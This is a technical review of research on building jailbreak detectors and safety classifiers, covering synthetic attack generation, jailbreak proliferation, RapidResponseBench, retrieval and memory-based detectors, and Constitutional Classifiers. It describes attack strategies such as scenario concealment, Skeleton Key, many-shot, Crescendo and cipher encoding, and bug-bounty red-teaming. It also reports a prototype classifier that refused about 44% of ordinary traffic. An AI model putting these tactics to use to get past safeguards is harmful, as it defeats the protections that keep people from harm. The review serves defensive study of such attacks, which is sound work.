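In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) proposed IMAGINE, a method that changes the tactic first and then steers the results. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 600 pairs, each containing a plain harmful request and a version that concealed it in a scenario. The loss gave a weight of 0.8 to imitating the concealed version and 0.2 to not matching its embedding too closely, so that the model would invent scenarios instead of memorizing those in the pairs.

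They then trained six copies of this model, one after another. The first copy learned to write variants that were closer to harmful requests than to harmless ones. Each later copy also had to move away from what the earlier copies had written. For copy *t*, the loss was

$$L=0.2\sum_{i<t}L_{\text{con}}^{i}+0.6\,L_{\text{topic}}+0.2\,L_{\text{dis}}$$

The contrastive term, L<sub>con</sub>, is the average squared distance among the new variants minus their average squared distance from the variants of an earlier copy *i*. If those averages are 2 and 5, the term is −3. If the new variants are further from the earlier ones, so that the second average is 8, the term falls to −6. Training rewards lower values, so it favours copies whose variants are close to each other and far from those of earlier copies.

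The distance term, L<sub>dis</sub>, pulls variants towards plain harmful requests and away from harmless ones. The topic term penalizes a variant that is too similar to the original request. Liu and colleagues also credit the topic term with preventing drift, but their printed formula doesn't penalize a variant for straying from its original request. Only the distance term counteracts drift, and its weight is just 0.2.

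Some of the researchers' published variants drift from the original request. One request was for a book promoting illegal drugs. Its six variants include a question about how the public received such a book and another about whether writing one would be legal. Both are reasonable questions. The researchers checked the 600 training pairs by hand, but they describe no similar check on the final variants.

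To test the data, the researchers used direct preference optimization to train three small chat models to refuse attacks. This method shows a model two answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Each dataset, including a control set of simple paraphrases, contributed 3,000 examples. The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for two published attack methods. GPTFuzzer mutates known jailbreak templates, and ReNeLLM rewrites a request and places it in a scenario. PKU-SafeRLHF is a public safety dataset.

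| Training data | Qwen2.5, GPTFuzzer | Qwen2.5, ReNeLLM | Llama 3.1, GPTFuzzer | Llama 3.1, ReNeLLM | Llama 3.2, GPTFuzzer | Llama 3.2, ReNeLLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None added | 100 | 100 | 76 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Paraphrases | 94 | 100 | 82 | 98 | 12 | 100 |
| IMAGINE | 90 | 92 | 4 | 78 | 4 | 68 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 90 | 100 | 28 | 26 | 22 | 98 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF and paraphrases | 92 | 86 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
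| PKU-SafeRLHF and IMAGINE | 0 | 84 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 34 |

IMAGINE worked best when added to PKU-SafeRLHF. On Qwen2.5, neither dataset alone brought GPTFuzzer's attack success rate below 90%, but together they brought it to zero. Adding the same number of paraphrases instead of IMAGINE did not achieve this, so having more data does not alone explain the improvement. The results against ReNeLLM were uneven. On Llama 3.1, PKU-SafeRLHF alone did far better than IMAGINE alone, and adding paraphrases to it helped as much as adding IMAGINE.

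New tactics and steering seem to depend on each other. TAP, another automated attack, initially had a 36% success rate against Llama 3.1. Data from the first stage alone lowered this to 20%, data from the second stage alone to 30%, and data from both stages to 0%.

These numbers deserve some caution because every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests only about 50 attempts per result. Liu and colleagues also appear to have chosen some of their settings by comparing success rates on the same attacks that they report. They tested for side effects with MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and Qwen2.5's score fell from 67.7% to 63.5% after training on IMAGINE plus another safety dataset. MMLU is a poor test of whether the model now refuses harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. It may have learned to do so, because some of the "attacks" in the training data are harmless questions.

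### Checking that the harmful goal survived

The usual check is to give a judge model the seed's goal and the variant, and ask whether the variant is still a request for the same thing. The goal must be supplied separately because a judge given only a long story about a proofreader may flag it as suspicious and miss that nobody in it asks for the ending any more.

A developer can also let a model answer the variant and check whether the answer is harmful. This is a more direct test, but it throws away good attacks that the answering model happens to refuse. A detector should still learn from those, because another model might comply.

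Rewriting can also cause the opposite error, making examples harmful when the developer wants harmless ones. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), a generator makes harmless prompts look riskier until a safety-trained model refuses them. A separate judge then checks whether each refused prompt is actually harmful, and the generator revises any that are. Without the judge, the refused prompts labelled harmless could include real requests for harm.

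### Refusals in the data

Generators have safety training too, so they may refuse to write an attack. If the developer's script saves the refusal as a variant, it enters the dataset mislabelled as an attack. A search for common refusal phrases catches the obvious cases, but it misses variants in which the generator softened the request instead of refusing, which the developer can find only by checking whether each variant keeps the original goal.

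Removing refusals leaves another problem, because generators refuse some topics much more than others. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, generated Polish prompts for a content-safety classifier with an OpenAI model on Microsoft's Azure service. For sexual content, they removed only 12 refusals and kept 272 samples. For self-harm, the service's content filter let through only 14 of 200 requests. They respected the filter and instead built 200 self-harm prompts from templates that combined lists of verbs, targets, actions and contexts. Templated text probably varies less than text from a language model, so a category that is hard to generate may end up with few examples or with repetitive ones.

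Some developers choose a generator that refuses less. Rad and colleagues picked Mixtral for this reason, after early experiments with safety-trained models such as Llama 3 went less well. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses a helpful-only model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. The model worked from a written policy to generate conversations that the policy should block or allow, up to a theoretical maximum of 60,000. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each conversation on six yes-or-no criteria, and the researchers compared the grades with the intended label. This check is needed because a generator that never refuses can still write a conversation that doesn't match its label. The final dataset had 46,623 conversations.

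### Duplicates

A variant can duplicate its seed, another variant or an example from elsewhere in the dataset. GRAID's similarity limit applies only between a variant and its seed, so four variants could all differ from the seed and still be nearly identical to each other. Comparing every pair among 10,000 variants takes about 50 million comparisons, which is manageable, and a nearest-neighbour index makes it faster.

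A strict similarity limit can cause variants to fail the goal check, because the easiest way to make a text less similar to its source is to change its goal. Developers should therefore repeat the goal check whenever they regenerate a variant that was too close to its source. They should also put each seed and all its variants together in either the training set or the test set, to keep near-copies of training examples out of the test.

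### Wrong labels from the start

A faithful variant can still have the wrong label if its seed was mislabelled. Datta and Rajasekar found a prompt in WildGuard's test set that is labelled a jailbreak but asks how to translate a historical novel. It uses jailbreak tactics, telling the model to play a linguist and override all previous requests, but has no harmful goal. If a developer uses it as a seed and writes three faithful variants that keep its label, there will be four wrong labels instead of one.

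Conversations are harder to label because an early turn may seem harmless until a later one reveals its purpose. Zhou and colleagues gave each turn one of four labels, from benign to malicious, based on everything said up to that point. Copying the final label to every turn would teach a detector to flag ordinary questions.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 variants and 1,500 of them have lost their harmful goal. A filter removes 80% of those 1,500 and wrongly discards 5% of the other 8,500.

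| | Before filtering | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful goal intact | 8,500 | 425 | 8,075 |
| Harmful goal lost | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,625 | 8,375 |

The filter cuts the share of mislabelled variants from 15% to 3.6%. The 300 that remain could still harm a detector more than 300 random errors would. They use a jailbreak's tactic but have no harmful goal, so they are in effect benign counterparts labelled "attack". A detector trained on them may learn to flag role-play or fictional framing itself, which would raise its false-positive rate on harmless prompts that use it.

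The 425 discarded variants may include some of the attacks that would be most useful for training the detector, because a judge is most likely to miss the harmful goal when a variant hides it well. Developers could have people review borderline cases instead of discarding all of them, although this costs more.

### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

The 80% in the example assumes that the judge catches every kind of error equally well. This is unlikely if the judge resembles the generator. Suppose the generator treats any question about a crime as a request for help committing it. It will write harmless questions about crime and label them as attacks, and a judge that makes the same mistake will approve them. GRAID is exposed to this problem because Mixtral both writes and judges the variants. If a judge caught only half of the 1,500 bad variants, 750 would remain and 8.5% of the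 labels would be wrong.

A second judge helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If two judges each miss 20% of the bad variants independently, both will miss 4%, or 60 of the 1,500. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both will miss all 300, and the second judge adds nothing. Real judges fall somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. With that correlation, the two judges in the example would both miss about 110. For *n* judges with correlation ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same information is roughly

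$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

For ten judges and ρ = 0.21, this gives about 3.5, which matches the estimate by Hossain and colleagues. Their judges were not checking jailbreak variants, so the correlation could be higher or lower for that task.

Choosing a generator and a judge from different companies should make their errors somewhat less alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture. It also found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, so upgrading both the generator and the judge may make their remaining mistakes more alike. Even a different type of judge may not be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a specialized decision model, on grading tasks, and the language models repeated nearly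 all of Jev's confident errors.

Another option is to use many models to write the variants. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes using 74 open-source models to write training data for a safety classifier, then verifying the data. This should prevent one model's habits from dominating the data, but the models and the verifier may still share misunderstandings.

Agreement between models therefore can't replace a sample that people have labelled. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. In MoCHA, for example, the automatic filter removed only one plain request from the set later used as seeds, which could mean that the requests were almost all sound or that the filter was too lenient. Zhou and colleagues also read more than 100 of these requests themselves, which is better evidence. But even if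 someone reads 100 random variants and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%, nearly as high as the 3.6% left by the filter in the example.

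## Adapting a detector from a few observed attacks

A developer who discovers a new jailbreak may have only one or two examples of it, and a detector retrained on so few might learn to recognize little beyond those prompts. In *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024), researchers at Anthropic, New York University and the MATS research programme generated more examples.

They were pessimistic about fixed defences, because attackers had broken even strong ones within hours of release. They proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each kind soon after it appears. Some attacks will succeed before the developer responds. The approach assumes the developer can recognize a harmful answer afterwards, even if the check is too slow to run while the user waits.

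### Jailbreak proliferation

Jailbreak proliferation turns an observed attack into many variants that use the same strategy for different goals. The generator receives the attack and a new harmful goal. It summarizes the attack's strategy, then writes a prompt that applies it to the new goal. For the library's proofreader story, the summary might be "claims a professional need to see hidden text".

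Peng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the generator. They made 1,000 attempts per attack strategy, spread evenly across different harmful goals.

Some variants lost their harmful goal. One was meant to be a request for bomb-making instructions but became a request for instructions on building a device to warn neighbours of an emergency. The final training sets held about 6,000 attacks for six strategies, so the researchers seem to have kept nearly every attempt, including the failures. The detector still improved, but these mislabelled variants may have taught it to flag some harmless prompts.

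### Six attacks and their altered versions

To test the idea, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark called RapidResponseBench from six published attack strategies. They also altered each strategy to imitate an attacker who changes a jailbreak after the developer starts blocking it. They call the altered versions out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

| Attack | How it works | Altered version |
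|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies | Also disguises some of the words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program that the target must complete | Hides it in an unfinished paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the target to attach warnings to harmful answers instead of refusing | Adds another instruction that competes with the safety rules |
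| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads a conversation gradually towards the request | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

For each strategy, the researchers generated 100 attacks for training, 100 for the main test and 100 altered ones. The three sets used different requests from AdvBench, but AdvBench contains many near-duplicates, so some test requests were probably similar to training requests.

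The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama Guard 2, an input classifier with 8 billion parameters, screened the prompts for all three. Another language model judged whether each attack produced a harmful response.

### Five ways to use the variants

Peng and colleagues compared five defences. All of them used the observed attacks, the variants and harmless prompts from WildChat:

- **Guard Fine-tuning** trains Llama Guard 2 further on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts.
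- **Regex** has Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a text-matching pattern for each attack. Claude revises the pattern if it misses the attack or matches a harmless prompt.
- **Embedding** trains a simple classifier (logistic regression) on the prompts' embeddings.
- **Guard Few-shot** finds the five known attacks most similar to an incoming prompt and shows them to Llama Guard 2 as examples.
- **Defense Prompt** has Claude write a short reminder that neutralizes each known attack. When a similar prompt arrives, the system appends the matching reminder before the target model sees it.

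After fine-tuning the classifier, the researchers adjusted its threshold so that the system refused as many prompts in the training data as before. Otherwise, the classifier could have reduced attack success just by flagging more prompts of every kind.

### Results after one example per strategy

Guard Fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered versions. These are relative reductions, so if half of all attacks had succeeded before, about 0.2% and 3.2% would succeed afterwards. The 99.6% figure is also based on very few remaining successes, about seven at most, because the main test had at most 1,800 attacks across the three models.

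Regex also did well on the original strategies, with a more than 15-fold reduction from one example, but it deteriorated much more on the altered versions. An attacker can defeat a pattern by changing the words it matches. Embedding had the same weakness, while Guard Few-shot deteriorated less. All five defences refused more WildChat prompts than the original system, though the increase for Guard Fine-tuning was very small.

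With one observed example per strategy and no variants, Guard Fine-tuning left an average attack success rate of 12% across the original and altered attacks. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. When the researchers used fewer variants, they repeated examples to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from new examples, not from more training data.

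The other defences gained less. Attack success rates against Regex and Embedding fell by roughly half. Defense Prompt did better than Guard Fine-tuning when neither had any variants, but it barely improved as the number of variants grew.

Using a more capable generator helped less than generating more variants. With Guard Fine-tuning, switching from the weakest to the strongest generator, among models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, cut the attack success rate by about 40%, while going from no variants to the maximum number cut it by almost 90%. Some stronger generators did worse than weaker ones, and the other defences hardly benefited from stronger generators. Peng and colleagues suggest that a generator's usefulness may also depend on how diverse its variants are, how closely it resembles the model that wrote the attacks, and how readily it refuses. A developer with a limited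 budget should probably spend it on more variants before a larger generator.

### Why the benchmark may be too easy

Software generated all the test attacks. Some strategies fill in fixed templates and others use a language model to write the prompts, so attacks of the same kind often share wording or structure. The many-shot attack is an extreme case, because Peng and colleagues added the same sentence to every user message after Llama Guard 2 blocked the usual form. A detector could catch both versions of the attack by learning that sentence. People who share and edit jailbreaks by hand would probably produce more varied prompts.

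The altered versions were also close to the originals. Adding examples to a many-shot prompt or changing the code in a cipher attack will challenge a detector that has memorized exact text, but neither is a new tactic. The 93.6% reduction therefore measures resistance to small modifications. That is useful because attackers do modify known jailbreaks, but the result may not hold for unfamiliar attacks.

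Another weakness is that the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same collection, WildChat. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have kept refusals low partly by fitting the classifier to that collection. Automatic filters had also removed inappropriate content from the prompts, so the test probably contained few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as legitimate security questions or violent fiction. People wrote the harmless prompts while software produced the attacks, so differences in style may explain some of the detector's success.

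The researchers generated the test attacks in advance, so no attacker could probe the updated detector and adjust the attacks. They warn that someone who knows how the system responds might design attacks to evade it.

They also trained on all six strategies together, but real attacks appear one after another, and each update could make the detector worse at recognizing earlier ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested its detector on successive waves of attacks. The detector needed a median of 2 update steps to reach its best defence rate on a wave, compared with 4 for Llama Guard, although the slowest waves took 38 and 44 steps. It also retained more of what it had already learned than existing detectors did.

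Piet and colleagues provide a partial check using jailbreaks that people wrote in 2023. Retraining their detector weekly raised its detection rate from 95.8% to 99.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, whether the new labels came from people or from the detector itself. But the continuously retrained detector caught only 10% of successful attempts from AutoDAN and 14% from GCG, two automated attacks absent from its training data. The harmless prompts in this study also came from WildChat, so it doesn't show how either approach would handle harmless prompts from other users.

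Self-labelling also depended on having enough human-labelled data at the start. When the researchers began with one week of it instead of a month, the detector caught 97.3% of attacks using its own labels and 99.8% using human labels, both at a 0.3% false-positive rate. A detector that mislabels new attacks as harmless will train on those wrong labels at the next update.

### Finding the first example

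A developer can't generate variants of an attack that nobody has noticed. Peng and colleagues recommend monitoring and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. Anthropic's plan for meeting the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, a set of protections in its own safety policy, includes rapid response, real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and a bug bounty programme.

Piet and colleagues developed active monitoring, an automated way to find unfamiliar jailbreaks. It starts with prompts that drew a harmful response. A language model separates each prompt's tactic from its goal, and the system then combines the tactic with ten other harmful goals. If the resulting answers cover at least five categories of harm, the system flags the original prompt as a universal jailbreak. In the library, the system would take a suspicious proofreader story, replace the request for the ending with other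 forbidden requests, and check whether the chatbot grants those too.

Active monitoring caught 51% of successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of successful GCG attacks, far more than the retrained detector. It tests how a prompt affects a model, so it can catch attacks with unfamiliar wording. But its false-positive rate was about 1%, and it checks for attacks only after a model has given a harmful answer. Piet and colleagues therefore suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, who could add confirmed ones to the detector's training data.

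Rapid response is a poor main defence when a single answer could cause severe harm, because the developer reacts only after an attack has worked. Peng and colleagues say it suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker needs many exchanges with the model to do serious harm.

### Retrieval while the detector runs

A developer can also adapt the detector without changing its weights by adding new attacks to a store that the detector searches for each prompt. Guard Few-shot works this way, and *Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea further.

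The system retrieves known attacks similar to the incoming prompt and uses them to infer the harmful request and the strategy that disguises it. Each stored attack comes with its plain request, an analysis and guidance. If someone sends the library a new proofreader story, a stored example could help the model recognize that the story is a pretext and that the user wants the ending. The developer can add a new strategy without training and adjust how readily the system rejects prompts.

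Yang and colleagues report that the system made two strong attacks, PAIR and PAP (which rewrites requests using persuasion techniques), much less effective while rejecting few harmless prompts. According to *RAD Database and Paper-Core Evaluation Data*, the published store has 10,991 records built from 892 harmful requests. The test requests don't overlap with these 892, but the store includes attacks made with both PAIR and PAP. Results with the full store therefore measure how well the system recognizes known strategies applied to new goals.

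The test also includes 313 synthetic benign counterparts, which are too few to measure a very low false-positive rate. Even if the system accepted all 313, its actual false-positive rate on such prompts could be nearly 1%.

Two related methods use retrieval to change the guarded model's answer rather than to detect attacks. *Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* (2026) uses retrieval to strengthen refusals of attacks on agents. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds similar attacks and suitable refusals to the model's prompt.

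Chen and colleagues tested their method on attacks from RapidResponseBench. In a store of up to 50,000 examples, adding 8 to 16 examples of ReNeLLM or Skeleton Key was enough for the search to find the right kind of attack almost every time. However, retrieving the right examples did not always stop the attack. With 100 examples of each attack in the store, the average attack success rate across three models fell from 58.3% to 9.7% for ReNeLLM, but only from 53.4% to 20.4% for Skeleton Key.

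### Immune-memory detection

Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, compare activations instead of text. They model their detector loosely on how an immune system remembers infections. The detector's memory holds activations from earlier attacks and harmless prompts, taken from the layer where the two groups differ most.

When a prompt arrives, the system retrieves the most similar stored examples and averages the attacks and the harmless prompts separately. It labels the new prompt a jailbreak if

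$$\cos(h_a,h_x)>\cos(h_b,h_x)$$

Here *h<sub>x</sub>* is the new prompt's activation vector, *h<sub>a</sub>* is the average for the retrieved attacks and *h<sub>b</sub>* is the average for the retrieved harmless prompts. If the two cosines are 0.8 and 0.6, the preliminary label is "jailbreak".

A language model (GPT-4o mini) then drafts a response to the prompt. A second instance reviews the prompt, the draft and the preliminary label, and triggers another attempt if it finds a problem. The final result goes into the memory, but new records first enter a temporary store that the system doesn't search. This reduces the risk that a wrong verdict will immediately affect later ones.

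Leng and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on five open-weight models. The system's average detection rate ranged from 70% to 93% depending on the model, compared with 44% to 70% for Llama Guard. These are plain averages of the published detection rates, while the paper's own averages also include F1 scores. Attacks translated into Zulu were much harder to detect. The system caught 92% of them on one model but only 19% on two others, and Llama Guard did better than the system on three of the five models.

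The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. These are the detection rates, in per cent, with Llama-2 7B as the guarded model:

| Attack | Memory only | Response and review only | Full system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG | 76 | 93 | 99 |
| AutoDAN | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| PAIR | 72 | 57 | 76 |
| DrAttack | 55 | 75 | 65 |
| Base64 encoding | 0 | 88 | 60 |
| Translation into Zulu | 3 | 16 | 19 |
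| Mean | 50.2 | 70.8 | 69.5 |

The memory did not improve detection on average, although Leng and colleagues conclude that both parts are indispensable. It helped considerably with PAIR and slightly with three other attacks, but it worsened detection on Base64, a common way of encoding text, and on DrAttack, which splits a request into harmless-looking pieces. Used alone, the memory missed every Base64 attack. The reviewing model receives the memory's preliminary label, so a wrong "harmless" label may have caused it to miss attacks it would otherwise have caught.

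This comparison appears to include only attacks, so it can't measure false positives. Leng and colleagues report very few false positives on three other datasets that include harmless prompts. They also found that detection improved over ten rounds of attacks when the memory could grow, and stayed flat when it couldn't.

### Retraining or retrieval

Each update requires generating thousands of variants and retraining the detector once. Guard Fine-tuning took one pass through about 12,000 examples, or roughly 375 training steps, and changed only a small set of added weights. After training, checking a prompt takes the same amount of compute as before.

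Retrieval avoids the training but adds work to every prompt. In a test by Chen and colleagues, retrieving four examples raised the total running time from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds and memory use from 30.3 to 59.5 gigabytes. More than half of the extra time came from generating answers with longer prompts, and the rest from the search. Their retrieval model had 7 billion parameters, so a smaller one would reduce the time and memory needed. Immune-memory detection took 2.94 seconds per query in one measurement, about four times as long as Llama Guard, but elsewhere the same paper reports an added delay of around 10 seconds. That would be hard to accept in a chatbot that has to reply quickly.

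A retrieval store is faster to update than a trained detector. A developer can add a new attack as soon as it is confirmed and labelled, and can delete it just as easily if the label turns out to be wrong. Retraining requires generating variants, training, setting a threshold and deploying the new detector. Developers still need to test both kinds of update on harmless prompts. In Alanova and colleagues' experiment, enlarging the store raised false positives as well as detections.

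The closest comparison of accuracy is between Guard Few-shot and Guard Fine-tuning, because both started with the same classifier, attacks and variants. Fine-tuning had the lower attack success rate on both the original and the altered attacks. A developer could still use both, with retrieval as a quick patch while preparing the variants and retraining the detector.

Neither retraining nor retrieval is dependable when an attack resembles nothing the developer has collected. Piet and colleagues' results on AutoDAN and GCG show this for retraining. Retrieval returns the nearest examples even if they are irrelevant. Immune-memory detection is especially vulnerable to this problem because its first stage compares two similarities without requiring either to be high. If an unfamiliar attack scores 0.12 against the stored attacks and 0.13 against the harmless prompts, the preliminary label is "benign".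 Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method may struggle with highly novel attacks.

A detector can treat unfamiliar inputs as suspicious. *JailDAM* (2025), a detector for models that accept images and text, tries to reconstruct each input's features from its memory and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of harm. This could catch an attack with no close match in memory, but a harmless, unusual request may look just as unfamiliar. Since harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, a developer would probably do better to send unfamiliar prompts for further checks than to refuse them.

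## Training for broad coverage and against a learning generator

Retraining and retrieval both start from attacks already seen. To prepare for new ones, a developer can write rules for what the detector should block, have a generator produce examples disguised in many ways, and train the detector on them before release. The developer can also train the generator, rewarding it for variants that the current detector gets wrong. Anthropic has tested detectors built the first way against thousands of hours of human attempts to get past them, but there is much less evidence for training against a learning generator.

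### From written rules to training data

Sharma and colleagues described the first approach in January 2025. It starts with a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. For the library chatbot, a harmful category might be "revealing who the murderer is" and a harmless one "discussing the detective's character".

The rules on chemical weapons forbid help with acquiring, producing or weaponizing certain chemicals. The list of topics to treat as harmless is much longer. It includes school chemistry and cleaning products, but also fake IDs and phishing scams, which are harmful but unrelated to chemical weapons. Listing them keeps the detector focused on chemical weapons. Other entries use words from the harmful rules in innocent senses, such as scaling up farm production or improving one's concentration at work. These entries act as benign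 counterparts, because a detector that flagged every mention of "scaling up production" would wrongly flag the farming example.

A helpful-only model writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and a prompted model filters out accidental refusals. Augmentation then changes the form of the text but keeps its meaning. The developer translates it, paraphrases it, varies the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user's message), applies known jailbreak techniques, or combines several of these.

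Automated red teaming adds more attacks. The helpful-only model receives descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and a forbidden request from the earlier data, then writes a new attack. For long prompts and conversations, it writes a template and then fills it in. Sharma and colleagues also added large pools of harmless text, which they collected from outside contractors instead of Claude's users.

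Because the seeds are rules, the developer can cover a new kind of harm by editing the rules and regenerating the data. Tactics are harder to extend because they come from lists of known techniques. The method therefore covers a wide range of harmful goals but mostly varies and combines existing tactics.

Sharma and colleagues warn that poor attacks may make the detector worse, and they recommend confirming that each one draws a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. They also recommend keeping harmless examples away from the boundary between harmless and harmful, where labels become unreliable. This seems sensible, but examples near the boundary would also teach the detector the most about legitimate questions. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test all of this advice in controlled experiments.

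### Training the input and output classifiers

The input classifier is a language model fine-tuned to output its classification as the next token after the prompt. Sharma and colleagues also trained it to block prompts that ask for a coded answer, which the output classifier might not be able to interpret.

The output classifier has a harder task, since it must judge an answer while the model is still writing it. Each training answer has a single label, but the classifier produces a score after every token. For an answer of *T* tokens, the loss is

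$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{NTP}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{BCE}(y,p_t)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the predicted probability of harm after *t* tokens. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is large when a confident prediction does not match the label. The remaining term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which limits overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

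The developer could use the latest score as *p<sub>t</sub>*, or the highest score so far. The highest score matches how the system works in practice, because one high score is enough to stop the answer and the system can't take back text that the user has already seen. However, training on the highest score alone can be unstable, because only one token then affects each update. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from one to the other:

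$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,s_t+\omega\max_{i\le t}s_i$$

The score after token *t* is *s<sub>t</sub>*, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. If the first three scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, then *p*<sub>3</sub> is 0.2 when ω is 0, 0.45 when ω is 0.5, and 0.7 when ω is 1.

Sharma and colleagues checked 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts to see whether the classifier stopped them too late to be of much use. Harmful information had appeared before the cut-off in only 1.17% of them.

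### The prototype and the later version

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports on two main systems, and their results are easy to mix up.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model |
| Rules | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Main test | Human red-teamers | Automated attacks |
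| Result | No report answered all ten questions | Attack success rate fell from 86% to under 5% |
| Effect on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused | 0.38 percentage points more refused |

For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through the bug bounty platform HackerOne, and about 183 actively participated. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions, and spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

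None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required detail similar to an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

Even these partial successes were probably less serious than they look. In many of the best reports, participants exploited the automatic grading, either by rewording a question until it was almost harmless or by asking for very long answers that gained points through their length. On the other hand, participants were paid once an answer had half the detail, so they had little reason to seek more.

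A system that refuses 44% of traffic is unusable, so for the later version Sharma and colleagues expanded the augmentation and the rules describing harmless content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations they tested, although the rise was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

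The later version did not go through the bug bounty, so the thousands of hours of human testing and the low refusal rate come from different systems. Sharma and colleagues also chose the later version's thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false positives. The attack success rate of under 5% may therefore be optimistic.

### What came from the data and what came from the architecture

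Some experiments remove one part of the system at a time. On a 10% sample of prompts from the bug bounty, a model with no safety training had an attack success rate of about 16%, and ordinary safety training lowered this only to 14%. These rates are low probably because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the classifiers. Adding an input classifier produced the largest drop, to 2%. Then adding an output classifier blocked about three quarters of the remaining attacks, which lowered the rate to 0.5%.

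Training on synthetic data also helped. The later version's Haiku classifiers were more robust than classifiers made by prompting the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even when the prompt included 32 training examples. When Sharma and colleagues kept the classifier type fixed, robustness improved with more training data and generally with more kinds of augmentation. Larger classifiers also did better on the same data. These experiments support generating plenty of varied data, but none tested training on an equal number of human-written attacks instead of the generated ones.

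The researchers also set aside 5,681 attack attempts that used techniques absent from the augmentation. Output classifiers did better on these than on the other attacks. The techniques made the prompts unfamiliar but not necessarily the answers, and some answers were garbled in ways that probably looked suspicious. Output screening can therefore catch an attack even if its tactic never appeared in the training data.

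The clearest evidence on architecture comes from Cunningham and colleagues, whose exchange classifier had roughly half the rate of high-risk vulnerabilities of an older pair of classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. Better training data can't explain the improvement, because they used a standard input classifier and simply gave it the answer as well. Model size might explain part of it, because the older pair used a smaller model to check answers. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to every target question at half the detail of an unguarded model, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

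The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair because the larger model read every answer. Cunningham and colleagues then built two systems that use less compute, each with a first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The first stage is a small language model in one system and a probe in the final one. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, at half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

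| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Compute, relative to the older pair | Live traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage, small model first | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two-stage, probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are large and convincing, although newer models and software improvements account for some of them. The final system's advantage in robustness is much less certain. If it were as vulnerable as the other two-stage system, red-teamers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries about 48% of the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, this would happen about 12% of the time.

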